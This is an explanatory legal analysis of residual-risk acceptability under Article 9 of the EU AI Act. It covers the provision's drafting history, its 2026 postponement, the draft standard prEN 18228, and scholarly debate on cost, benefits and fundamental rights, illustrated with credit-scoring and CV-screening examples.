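# Residual risk and its acceptability under Article 9 of the EU AI Act

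## What Article 9 requires and how its wording changed

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few practices and places detailed product rules on systems it classes as high-risk. One of those rules, Article 9, requires the company or body responsible for a high-risk system to run a risk management system. This is a documented process for finding the harms the AI system could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reducing them, and deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. The AI system may go on the market only if that risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable" or set a threshold for it.

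### Who must comply

The duty falls on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for payment or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring model to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

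One of the two ways a system can be high-risk is through its use. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Software that rates a person's creditworthiness is an example. An Annex III system can avoid the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain other conditions.

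Others are high-risk because of the product they belong to. *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant chapter, sets out Article 6(1)'s two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body before it goes on the market. Software that looks for tumours in scans would qualify if medical-device law requires such an assessment for it.

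### Risk, hazard and residual risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but gives no formula for combining the two. The Act does not define "hazard" or "residual risk", although the central sentence of Article 9 depends on both. In ordinary product-safety usage, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its risk management measures.

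In the credit-scoring example, one hazard might be training data with very few self-employed applicants. The harm is an unjustified refusal, and the risk depends on how often the model would cause one and how badly it would hurt the applicant. If the provider collects better data and unjustified refusals become rarer but don't disappear, the risk from those that still occur is the residual risk for that hazard. Other hazards, such as a software fault or a loan officer who follows the score blindly, leave their own residual risks. The overall residual risk is the risk that remains from all the system's hazards taken together.

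Article 9 also uses the defined term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An employer who ran the credit model on job applicants would be misusing it in this way if the provider could reasonably have foreseen that use.

### The ten paragraphs

The European Commission's *Article 9*, a copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, has ten paragraphs. The first requires a risk management system that the provider documents and maintains. The second describes it as a "continuous iterative process" running through the system's whole lifecycle, with regular review, and breaks it into four steps:

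- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when deployers use the system for its intended purpose;
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate further risks that show up in data gathered after the system is on the market;
- (d) adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks identified in step (a).

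Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the design or development of the system, or by supplying adequate technical information. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider the combined effect of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, aiming to minimise risk while striking "an appropriate balance" in implementation. Besides risk management, these requirements cover data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and a measure taken for one may help or hinder another.

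Paragraph 5 requires measures that ensure "the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and "the overall residual risk" of the system are both "judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development and, where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. In doing so, it must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the context in which the deployer will presumably use the system.

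Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system, both to pick the right measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. Testing in real-world conditions is possible under Article 60. In every case, the provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Article 9 gives no figures for these thresholds, so the provider of the credit model could, for example, fix a maximum rate of wrongful refusals before running the test.

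Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Paragraph 10 lets providers that already run a risk management process under another EU law, such as medical device makers, include the Article 9 process in it.

### Harmonised standards

General wording of this kind is normal in EU product law. The European Ombudsman traces the practice to the "New Approach" of 1985, under which legislation contains only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical detail. For the AI Act, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing those standards at the Commission's request. Their joint committee, JTC 21, was set up in June 2021, and its draft standard on risk management is prEN 18228.

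Providers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but doing so gives them a legal advantage. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, another law-firm copy of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The presumption arises only after the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, so a draft, or even a finished standard without that citation, does not trigger it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. A provider that does not follow a harmonised standard can still comply with Article 9, but has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption.

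### The 2026 amendment and the application dates

Article 9 has been postponed, partly because the standards are late. Under the original timetable, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* preserves, most of the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, Article 9 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of an Annex I product. Recital 40 of the amending regulation attributes the delay to standards, guidance and national enforcement authorities all being behind schedule.

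Accounts differ on when the EU adopted this amendment, mainly because they refer to different steps. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's European federation, gives June 2026. The Official Journal text shows that Parliament settled its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

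The amendment changed which systems Article 9 covers but not the wording of Articles 8 and 9. Of the products covered by Annex I, the requirements for high-risk systems apply directly only to those under the laws in Section A. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products that stay in Section A, a new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where the product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. A provider that lawfully marketed at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

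### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the national governments, settled its version in late 2022, and Parliament voted on its amendments in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated the text that became law in 2024. Some of the legal commentary is older than that text. Jonas Schuett's *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), for instance, analyses only the original proposal.

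EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the 2021 wording alongside Parliament's amendments. Amendments 261 to 277 concern Article 9. The table compares the 2021 wording and these amendments with the Council's version and the final Act.

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction of risk through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
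| Risks to identify | "foreseeable" | "foreseeable" and "most likely to occur" | "reasonably foreseeable" | "reasonably foreseeable" |
| Test for residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Only risks the provider can reasonably address | No such limit | Limit on the risks in paragraph 2 | No such limit | Limit on the risks in the whole Article |
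| Weighing measures against benefits | Absent | Absent | Part of testing | Absent |
| State of the art | In Article 9 | In Article 8 | In Article 8 | In Article 8 |
| Article 9 duty to communicate residual risks | To the user | Absent | To the deployer, with the reasons | Absent |

The Council's version kept "as far as possible", but the final text uses Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". The negotiators dropped Parliament's proposal that providers involve experts and outside stakeholders in this step "when relevant". They adopted Parliament's "reasonably foreseeable" but not its longer list of things to protect, which included democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

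The Commission put misuse in a separate step, (b). The Council deleted that step, while Parliament merged it into (a). The final Act restores the separate step, but step (d) directs the provider's measures only at the risks from step (a). Parliament's version of (d) had referred to "points a and b", even though Parliament had deleted (b).

The limit in paragraph 3 comes from the Council's text, where it was the last sentence of paragraph 2 and covered "the risks referred to in this paragraph". The final text makes the sentence a separate paragraph and replaces "paragraph" with "Article", so that it also applies to the acceptability test in paragraph 5. The phrase "an appropriate balance" in paragraph 4 also comes from the Council. Parliament had proposed "appropriate and proportionate implementation" instead.

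Two of Parliament's amendments would have added detail on how to judge acceptability, but the final Act adopted only part of each. Amendment 268 required that residual risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Act omits "reasonably" but keeps other words from the amendment, including the limitation to "relevant" residual risk, where the Commission and the Council had "any". Amendment 273 would have made one purpose of testing "weighing any such measures against the potential benefits and intended goals" of the system. Paragraph 6 of the final Act takes the words "and targeted" from this amendment but omits the weighing.

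Two sentences in the Commission's proposal have no counterpart in today's Article 9. One required risk management measures to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", including as reflected in harmonised standards. That duty now appears in the European Commission's *Article 8*, which requires high-risk systems to comply with all the requirements of the section, including Article 9, taking into account their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art "on AI and AI-related technologies". The new wording does not mention harmonised standards.

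The other sentence required the provider to communicate the residual risks to the user, the proposal's word for the deployer. Parliament wanted deployers to also receive "the reasoned judgements made" about those risks. The Council had removed the sentence, and the final text follows the Council. Under paragraph 5, point (c), deployers still get the information that Article 13 requires. The 2021 version of point (c) said this information must cover, in particular, the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, but the final text omits those words too.

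## Finding risks, reducing them and informing deployers

### Which risks the provider must look for

Article 9 concerns harm to people, so the provider can leave its own commercial risks to other procedures. In the credit-scoring example, Article 9 covers an unjustified refusal but not the money a bank loses on bad loans. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the published draft of prEN 18228, similarly includes damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only where that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

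The search for risks starts from the system's intended purpose, which depends on what the provider writes in its instructions for use, sales material, other statements and technical documentation. Under the draft standard, the provider first considers the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then the system's risk-related characteristics, and then the hazards and the scenarios in which they could lead to harm. The credit model's purpose might be to assess consumer loan applications. One relevant characteristic is that the model learned from a bank's past decisions, which included too few self-employed applicants. In one scenario, the model treats a freelancer's irregular income as a sign of financial trouble, and the bank refuses a loan that the freelancer could have repaid.

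The Act does not define when a risk is "known" or "reasonably foreseeable". Jonas Schuett, writing about the 2021 proposal, counts a risk as known if the harm has already happened or is certain to happen. The test is what the provider could have found out with reasonable effort, so a firm cannot claim ignorance of a fault listed in a public incident database. Schuett counts a risk as foreseeable if the harm has not yet happened but the provider can already identify the risk.

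That leaves open how long the provider must keep looking for risks. As a rule of thumb, Schuett proposes that the greater the potential harm, the more effort the provider must put into foreseeing it. A provider should find it extremely difficult to argue that a catastrophic risk was unforeseeable, because otherwise firms could escape responsibility for serious harm by not looking very hard.

Göhsl, a legal scholar who applies the economics of accident law to Article 9, takes the contrary view that the provider may stop searching when the next step would cost more than its expected benefit. On this view, a more serious harm does not necessarily call for a more expensive search. Suppose another round of tests costs €200,000 and has a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause €5 million of harm. The expected benefit is €50,000, so the provider may stop. If the fault would cause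 €50 million of harm, the expected benefit is €500,000 and the provider must run the tests.

As the example shows, severity still matters in Göhsl's test, because a worse harm makes finding it more valuable. The two scholars disagree mainly about searches that are expensive and very unlikely to find anything. Göhsl accepts that such a search might uncover a major risk but still would not require it. The final text, which added "reasonably" after Schuett wrote, gives Göhsl some support. But Göhsl's test requires the provider to estimate the probability of discovering something nobody has thought of yet, which can be little more than a guess. Schuett's rule is vaguer but easier to apply before the facts are known.

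Step (c) adds risks discovered after the system is on the market. Schuett points out that these include even unforeseeable misuse, once the provider has data showing that it happens.

Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably address through the system itself or the information supplied with it. If a bank charges all its borrowers excessive interest, for example, the risk falls outside the Article because the harm comes from the bank's pricing policy and no change to the credit model would help. But a risk is still covered if a clear instruction would make the harm less likely.

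Under a literal reading of paragraph 3, Article 9 does not apply at all to grave risks that nobody can reasonably reduce. Even the test of whether the residual risk is acceptable would not cover them, which is awkward because the risks that are hardest to reduce would get the least scrutiny. It makes more sense to read the paragraph as dividing responsibility between the provider and others, such as deployers. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes the Council's original version as one of several attempts to keep the burden of risk management in proportion to the risk. That aim does not require exempting a provider whose own system causes the harm, although the text would let a provider argue for the exemption.

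### Foreseeable misuse

*Recital 65*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes foreseeable misuse as use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the particular system's characteristics. The draft standard adds that misuse can be intentional or unintentional and that the provider must consider all types of relevant users.

A loan officer who wants to approve a customer might re-enter the application with slightly different income figures until the score is high enough. This misuse is deliberate, but anyone who knows how sales targets work could predict it. By contrast, the provider could hardly predict that a charity would use the model to choose host families for exchange students. If the provider later learned of this use from monitoring data, it would have to evaluate the risk under step (c).

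Providers cannot turn an ordinary use into misuse just by prohibiting it in a disclaimer. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to a summary by the law firm William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems*, the intended purpose of a broadly marketed system includes high-risk uses that its capabilities make feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer is not enough if the marketing effectively promotes those uses. The guidelines concern only classification (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), but the same definition of intended purpose applies in Article 9.

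The distinction matters because step (d) requires measures only against the risks from step (a), which covers intended use. Misuse appears in step (b). On this wording alone, the provider of the credit model could estimate how often loan officers re-enter doctored applications and then do nothing about it.

Paragraph 5(a) largely closes the gap. It requires the provider to eliminate or reduce "risks identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", and paragraph 2 includes the misuse risks in step (b) and the monitoring risks in step (c). These risks count as "identified" even though only step (a) uses the word "identification", because nobody can estimate a risk without identifying it first. A provider could more plausibly object that paragraph 5 as a whole is about the measures "referred to in paragraph 2, point (d)", so it may inherit the restriction to intended use.

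Other parts of the Act count against that narrow reading. Recital 65 describes the provider implementing mitigation measures for foreseeable risks in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack, but it can help a court choose between two readings of an unclear article. Article 14(2) also requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise the risks of foreseeable misuse, so a provider that read Article 9 narrowly would still have to take some measures against misuse. The draft standard covers misuse under risk identification, so the gap would not arise for a provider that followed it. The better view is that providers must act on foreseeable misuse and that the reference to point (a) alone is a drafting flaw.

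Under Recital 65, measures against foreseeable misuse should not require the provider to give the AI system "specific additional training", although the recital encourages providers to consider it. For example, the provider of the credit model could lock the income field after the first submission, or alert a manager to repeated entries, without retraining the model to recognise doctored applications.

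### Design first, then controls, then information

Paragraph 5 sets out three kinds of measures: design, controls, and information or training. Schuett traces this list to the "three-step method" in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. The guide puts safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a clause on the same idea, titled "Hierarchy of risk control".

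For the hazard in the credit model, the three steps might look like this:

1. **Design.** The provider collects more records of self-employed borrowers, retrains the model and tests whether wrongful refusals in this group have fallen.
2. **Controls.** Some errors remain, so the software sends every proposed refusal of a self-employed applicant to a loan officer, who can overrule it.
3. **Information and training.** The instructions explain that the model is less reliable for people with short or irregular earnings records, and the provider trains loan officers to review those cases.

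After taking a measure, the provider has to estimate the risk again, because the measure may have worked less well than expected or caused a new problem. Collecting more data about self-employed people, for instance, may reduce discrimination but increase the risk to their privacy. Schuett considers two rounds of the whole process the minimum, one during development and one before release.

The wording of Article 9 suggests that the three steps come in order of priority, although this is not explicit. The provider must reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible, and controls are for risks that it "cannot" eliminate. It must also ensure all three points, so it cannot just pick the cheapest. A provider that could fix the data but only warned banks about the problem would therefore fail to meet point (a), however good the warning.

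The order also makes practical sense, because better data prevents some wrongful refusals whatever the loan officer does, while a warning prevents them only if the officer reads it, remembers it and is willing to disagree with the software. The applicant, who suffers the harm, may never see the warning.

### What "technically feasible" means

The extent of the design duty depends on the phrase "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, the phrase limits the duty only by whether the provider has the technical means to reduce the risk. If the provider could halve wrongful refusals among self-employed borrowers by buying 50,000 records of such borrowers for €3 million, it would have to buy them, even if the model earned less than that.

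Fraser and Bello y Villarino also read the 2021 wording, "as far as possible", strictly and concluded that it did not allow developers to take cost into account. They considered this unworkable because an AI developer can always add another safeguard and needs to know when to stop.

Göhsl, citing a commentary by Schneeberger and others, holds that the negotiators abandoned the strict standard when they removed "as far as possible". In Göhsl's view, "technically feasible" only means that providers should build compliance into a system's design. How much risk they must remove depends instead on the word "acceptable", which Göhsl interprets by comparing costs and benefits.

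The change of wording supports Göhsl's reading. Article 15(4) still uses "as far as possible" for the risk that a system which keeps learning will be influenced by its own biased outputs. Since the Act uses both phrases, its drafters may well have meant different things by them. Recital 65 also supports this reading, because it does not require providers to retrain a model to withstand misuse, even though this is often technically feasible. So at least for misuse, the Act does not require everything that engineers could do.

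But Göhsl's explanation makes the phrase "in as far as technically feasible" almost redundant, because paragraph 5(a) already expresses the idea of compliance by design when it requires the provider to reduce risk "through adequate design and development". The phrase must add something, most naturally a technical limit on how far the reduction has to go. Parliament had proposed wording that would have let providers weigh measures against a system's benefits, but the negotiators left it out. This also weakens any argument that borrows from Fraser and Bello y Villarino, because they welcomed Parliament's amendments as a package, and the negotiators kept "technically feasible" but dropped much of the language about reasonableness around it.

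The literal reading is hard to reconcile with other parts of Article 9. Step (d) calls for "appropriate" measures, and paragraph 4 for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the Act's requirements. Paragraph 3 more specifically limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. If the only way to reduce a risk at all would bankrupt the provider, the risk arguably falls outside Article 9. However, paragraph 3 applies to risks, not to individual measures. Wrongful refusals of self-employed applicants are clearly a risk that the provider can reasonably mitigate, for example by adding human review. Once the risk is within Article 9, paragraph 5(a) governs how far the provider must reduce it through design, and the €3 million purchase is still feasible.

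The state of the art, which Article 8 requires providers to take into account, offers a more useful stopping point. The draft standard defines it as a developed stage of technical capability that embodies generally accepted good practice, and says it does not necessarily include experimental research. A provider would therefore not have to adopt a method that exists only in a laboratory. A provider of credit models that refuses to buy additional records for under-represented groups will struggle to defend its decision if most other developers buy them, but will have a better case if none do.

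Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticise the concept of the state of the art as vague "to the point of being circular", because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. The concept also brings cost back into consideration indirectly, since what firms generally do depends partly on what they can afford.

On balance, the text supports a narrower claim than Göhsl's. The negotiators replaced the strict wording, and a provider does not have to try every conceivable measure. But Article 9 does not make cost a general excuse for leaving out a design change that is feasible and established in the field. No court has had to settle the point, because Article 9 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Bollard and colleagues reported that the Commission had not yet issued its guidance on compliance when it published its draft guidelines on classification.

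### What deployers must be told

The information duty in paragraph 5(c) refers to the Act's transparency rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*. The rule requires the instructions for use to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Recital 65, the deployer should know about these circumstances and take them into account when using the system.

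The instructions must also state the accuracy the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it and the circumstances that may affect it. They must describe the human oversight measures and any necessary maintenance. Where appropriate, they must also report how the system performs for specific groups and specify what input data it needs. A bank that bought the credit model would learn that scores are less reliable for applicants with short earnings records and that loan officers might be tempted to re-enter applications. It would also learn how refusals should be reviewed.

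The 2021 proposal would have required providers to disclose every residual risk, but the final Act does not. Article 13 covers the circumstances that may lead to risks, but it does not expressly require the provider to state how large each remaining risk is or why it judged that risk acceptable. The provider of the credit model must warn the bank about short earnings records, but it need not disclose an internal estimate that the model wrongly refuses one in 200 applicants with such records, or its reasons for accepting that figure.

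In practice, the two duties overlap considerably. If the provider has to report performance for self-employed applicants, the bank may be able to work out much of the residual risk itself. But it will not know why the provider accepted that risk, which makes it harder to notice if the reasons do not hold for its own customers. Some deployers will want those reasons when they carry out their fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27.

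A longer document would not necessarily help. Article 13 requires the information to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers, and a list of several hundred minor risks could make it harder for a loan officer to find the few that matter to them.

The choice of measures also depends on what deployers can understand, since paragraph 5 requires the provider to consider their expected knowledge and the context of use. A large bank with its own statisticians can probably interpret a score that comes with a margin of error, but a car dealer who arranges loans at the sales desk probably can't. A provider selling to car dealers might therefore replace the margin of error with a plain instruction to send uncertain cases to a specialist. The provider should also expect car dealers to make more mistakes, so more kinds of misuse are foreseeable.

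The same consideration helps decide when training is "appropriate". If a control depends on people recognising an unreliable score, and the provider cannot expect them to have that skill, the provider should train them or choose a control that doesn't require it. Training may be unnecessary for an expert customer, but the provider must still make any feasible design change, because paragraph 5(a) makes no exception for skilled deployers.

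## Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

### The provider judges first

Once the provider has reduced the risks, paragraph 5 requires that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". It does not say who judges, but someone has to decide before the system goes on the market, and CEN-CENELEC's draft standard gives that task to the provider. Recruitment software, for example, needs no outside approval before launch. A court or a market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks products on sale) might not see the provider's reasoning until something has gone wrong.

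The remaining risk must be acceptable as well as reduced, so a provider may do everything feasible and still have a system that is too harmful to sell. Teichmann concludes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that nobody should deploy a system if its risk remains unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures. Fraser and Bello y Villarino made a similar point about Parliament's draft. Scholars disagree about what makes a remaining risk acceptable, especially whether the provider may consider the cost of further measures and the usefulness of the system.

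### A CV-screening example

Suppose a provider sells software that screens CVs for employers. Of 2,000 qualified applicants over 50, the software wrongly rejects 8%, or 160 people, because it was trained on past decisions that favoured younger candidates. The provider can retrain the model on more balanced records (change A), which lowers the rate to 6%. It can then add a separate model for applicants with long careers (change B), which lowers the rate to 5.5%.

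To compare costs with benefits, the provider must put a monetary value on a wrongful rejection. It assumes €5,000, reasoning that the applicant loses a one-in-ten chance of a job worth €50,000 to them.

| Change | Wrongful rejections avoided | Cost | Benefit at €5,000 each | Cost per rejection avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | €40,000 | €200,000 | €1,000 |
| B, after A | 10 | €200,000 | €50,000 | €20,000 |
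| Both together | 50 | €240,000 | €250,000 | €4,800 |

### Whether cost counts

Göhsl proposes a two-step test. In the first step, the provider keeps adding measures as long as each one's marginal benefit exceeds its marginal cost. The provider of the CV software must therefore make change A but may skip change B. It has to assess B separately, because the two changes together cost slightly less than their combined benefit, even though B alone costs four times its benefit.

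Göhsl argues that a stricter rule would force providers to spend more on precautions than the precautions are worth, and that some would abandon useful systems as a result. That would conflict with the Act's aim of supporting innovation.

But the answer depends heavily on the price assumed for each rejection. Change B breaks even at €20,000, which the provider would reach by valuing the job at €200,000. That value is not absurd for a 55-year-old who may not get another offer. B would also break even if 2,000 such people applied every year and the software stayed in use for four years. The provider chooses these assumptions, and it has to pay for B if it chooses higher values.

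A literal reading of "technically feasible" avoids this problem by requiring both changes, whatever they cost.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a test of reasonableness, borrowed from negligence law. Common-law courts consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. Courts rarely put exact numbers on these factors. They mostly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between the risk and the effort spent on it, and in some countries they require no precautions against insignificant risks.

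One objection is that this leaves a company to make value judgments about other people's rights when it profits from deciding that a precaution is too expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take the objection seriously, but reply that a strict standard passes the same judgments to standards bodies and to whatever the industry treats as good practice. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts in order to keep up with OpenAI.

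They recommend resolving uncertainties in favour of caution and giving regulators and affected groups a say. The final Act only partly adopts this advice. Negotiators dropped Parliament's requirement to involve outside stakeholders when relevant, so a provider that relies on reasonableness today gets the flexibility without one of the safeguards meant to accompany it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino also suggest ALARP as a compromise, under which a provider may skip a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Change B costs four times its benefit, which may or may not be grossly disproportionate. Some risk managers accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is greater, so the same ratio could justify skipping a measure that prevents a minor inconvenience but not one that prevents deaths.

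Teichmann goes further and argues that the final Act already works this way. He places high-risk systems in the middle band of the ALARP model, where a risk is tolerable only if the provider has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. However, Article 9 does not mention reasonable practicability or gross disproportion. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible" in Article 15 as equivalent to ALARP, although the Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices. ALARP is a sensible proposal for applying the word "acceptable", but little in the text suggests that the legislators chose it.

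### Whether usefulness counts

In Göhsl's second step, the provider weighs the remaining risk against the system's usefulness. A very useful system could pass with a slightly higher risk than would be acceptable in a system of little use. Göhsl's examples are medical devices, recreational boats and software that decides who gets a bonus, which can all involve high-risk AI but do not benefit society equally.

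Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the Act's high-risk rules concentrate on preventing harm and do not weigh a system's benefits against its risks. Ebers regards this as a defect, because people normally take risks to gain something, and failing to use a good system can also do harm. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, supported the research, although Ebers describes the work as independent.

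Ebers's description of the text is convincing. Medical-device law expressly lets benefits outweigh risks, and Article 9 has no equivalent wording. Article 7(2)(j), which Ebers cites, does require the Commission to consider the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit" when it adds high-risk uses to Annex III. The drafters could have included a similar factor in Article 9. Parliament tried to have measures weighed against benefits, but the negotiated text left this out.

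Göhsl replies that Article 1 lists supporting innovation among the Act's purposes, so providers should read "acceptable" with benefits in mind. But Article 1 also calls for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, so it does not settle whether benefits should count. Ebers also considers the question open, and wants the Commission to use its guidelines and other powers to bring the Act closer to a balance of risks and benefits.

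A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. If a measure makes the system much less useful, the provider can argue that the measure is therefore not "appropriate" under step (d). For example, the CV provider could prevent most wrongful rejections by sending every application to a recruiter, but employers would then have little reason to use the software. The provider can use this argument only to choose between measures, not to offset the harm to rejected applicants against the hours that employers save.

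Benefits to the applicants themselves are a separate matter. If recruiters working without the software wrongly rejected 12% of older applicants, a system that wrongly rejects 6% would leave those applicants better off. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also compare systems with the status quo when they discuss benefits to fundamental rights. The comparison is relevant evidence, but the provider still has to explain why the software treats older applicants worse than younger ones.

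### Fundamental rights as a limit

Cost–benefit tests treat a wrongful rejection as a quantity that the provider can add up and trade off. Ebers argues that this suits fundamental rights badly, because an act is either lawful or unlawful and violations cannot be neatly ranked by severity. Risk analysis also tends to be based on the average person, so a gain for society as a whole can conceal severe harm to a few individuals. The objection about ranking complicates Ebers's own wish to count benefits, since economic gains cannot easily be shown to outweigh a violation whose severity is so hard to measure.

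The objection is right about the final legal question, because the software either unlawfully discriminated against a particular applicant or did not. It is less right about the earlier work of estimating and reducing risk. The likely frequency of discrimination is a matter of degree, and reducing wrongful rejections from 160 to 120 is clearly an improvement. But the provider cannot dismiss the remaining 120 just because preventing them would cost more than €5,000 each.

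The definitions in CEN-CENELEC's draft support the same conclusion, because "harm" includes any interference with fundamental rights, even if the person loses nothing by it or never finds out. An older applicant whom the software unfairly rejects therefore suffers harm even if she finds a better job the next day. A price based only on lost earnings would leave out that harm.

The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which can be limited under certain conditions. Rights law therefore also involves some balancing, but it starts by requiring a justification for the interference. Under EU equality law, for example, an employer can sometimes justify treating people differently by age if the treatment pursues a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

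Suppose the CV software wrongly rejects 4% of qualified younger applicants. After change A, the rate for applicants over 50 is still 6%, and the provider has to ask what justifies the gap. Change B would close only a quarter of the gap, so a rights test could require more than B. The test could also require less than B if the provider shows that the gap comes from a legitimate selection method and that no less harmful method would work. The €200,000 may help show whether B is a realistic alternative, but it does not by itself justify the gap.

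On the most defensible reading, the provider may consider cost when choosing between similarly effective measures and perhaps, to a limited extent, when a further measure would reduce the risk only slightly. Unlawful discrimination remains unacceptable however useful the system is.

### What the draft standard adds

The scope clause of the draft standard prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for risk acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The standard defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". A provider's own appetite for risk is therefore the wrong measure, although two honest providers could still disagree about what society accepts. A note to another definition recommends consultation, including with affected people, to bring different views into the criteria.

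The contents list of the May 2026 draft has separate clauses on setting criteria for residual risk and for overall residual risk, and separate clauses on evaluating each. Annex C, on fundamental rights, has a section on acceptability criteria for interferences with those rights. Annex D covers the objective evidence for the criteria. Both annexes are informative, meaning they give guidance and not requirements.

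The CV example shows why the overall judgment matters. Before testing, the provider set limits of 6% for each hazard and 8% for the whole system, measured as the share of qualified applicants over 50 whom the software wrongly rejects. After change A, the biased training data accounts for 6%, just within the limit. The provider then discovers a second hazard: the program that reads scanned CVs drops jobs from older documents, which causes the software to wrongly reject another 3%. Each hazard is within its own limit, but together they account for 9%, which exceeds the limit for the whole system.

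Each hazard passes on its own, but together they affect 9% of the group, or 180 people, so the system fails. Change B would not be enough, because the two hazards would still affect 8.5% of the group (5.5% plus 3%). The provider has to prevent at least 20 more wrongful rejections, and repairing the document reader may be the cheapest way to do so.

The two rates can simply be added because the hazards cause the same harm to different people. If the second hazard were a leak of applicants' health data, no simple sum would give the overall risk. For such cases, Göhsl recommends using several measures for whatever can be quantified, describing the rest in words, and having the company's leadership make and document the final trade-off.

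The standard is still a draft. *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), a notice from the Finnish standards body SFS, lists a comment period in Finland of 10 May to 9 July 2026. In Germany, the public could comment on CEN-CENELEC's draft from 11 September to 11 November. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a fast-track procedure to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. If the result at this stage is positive, they skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version, so criticism of the acceptability clauses might not change the first edition. A catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft lists a publication date of 30 March 2027, which is later than the end-of-2026 target.

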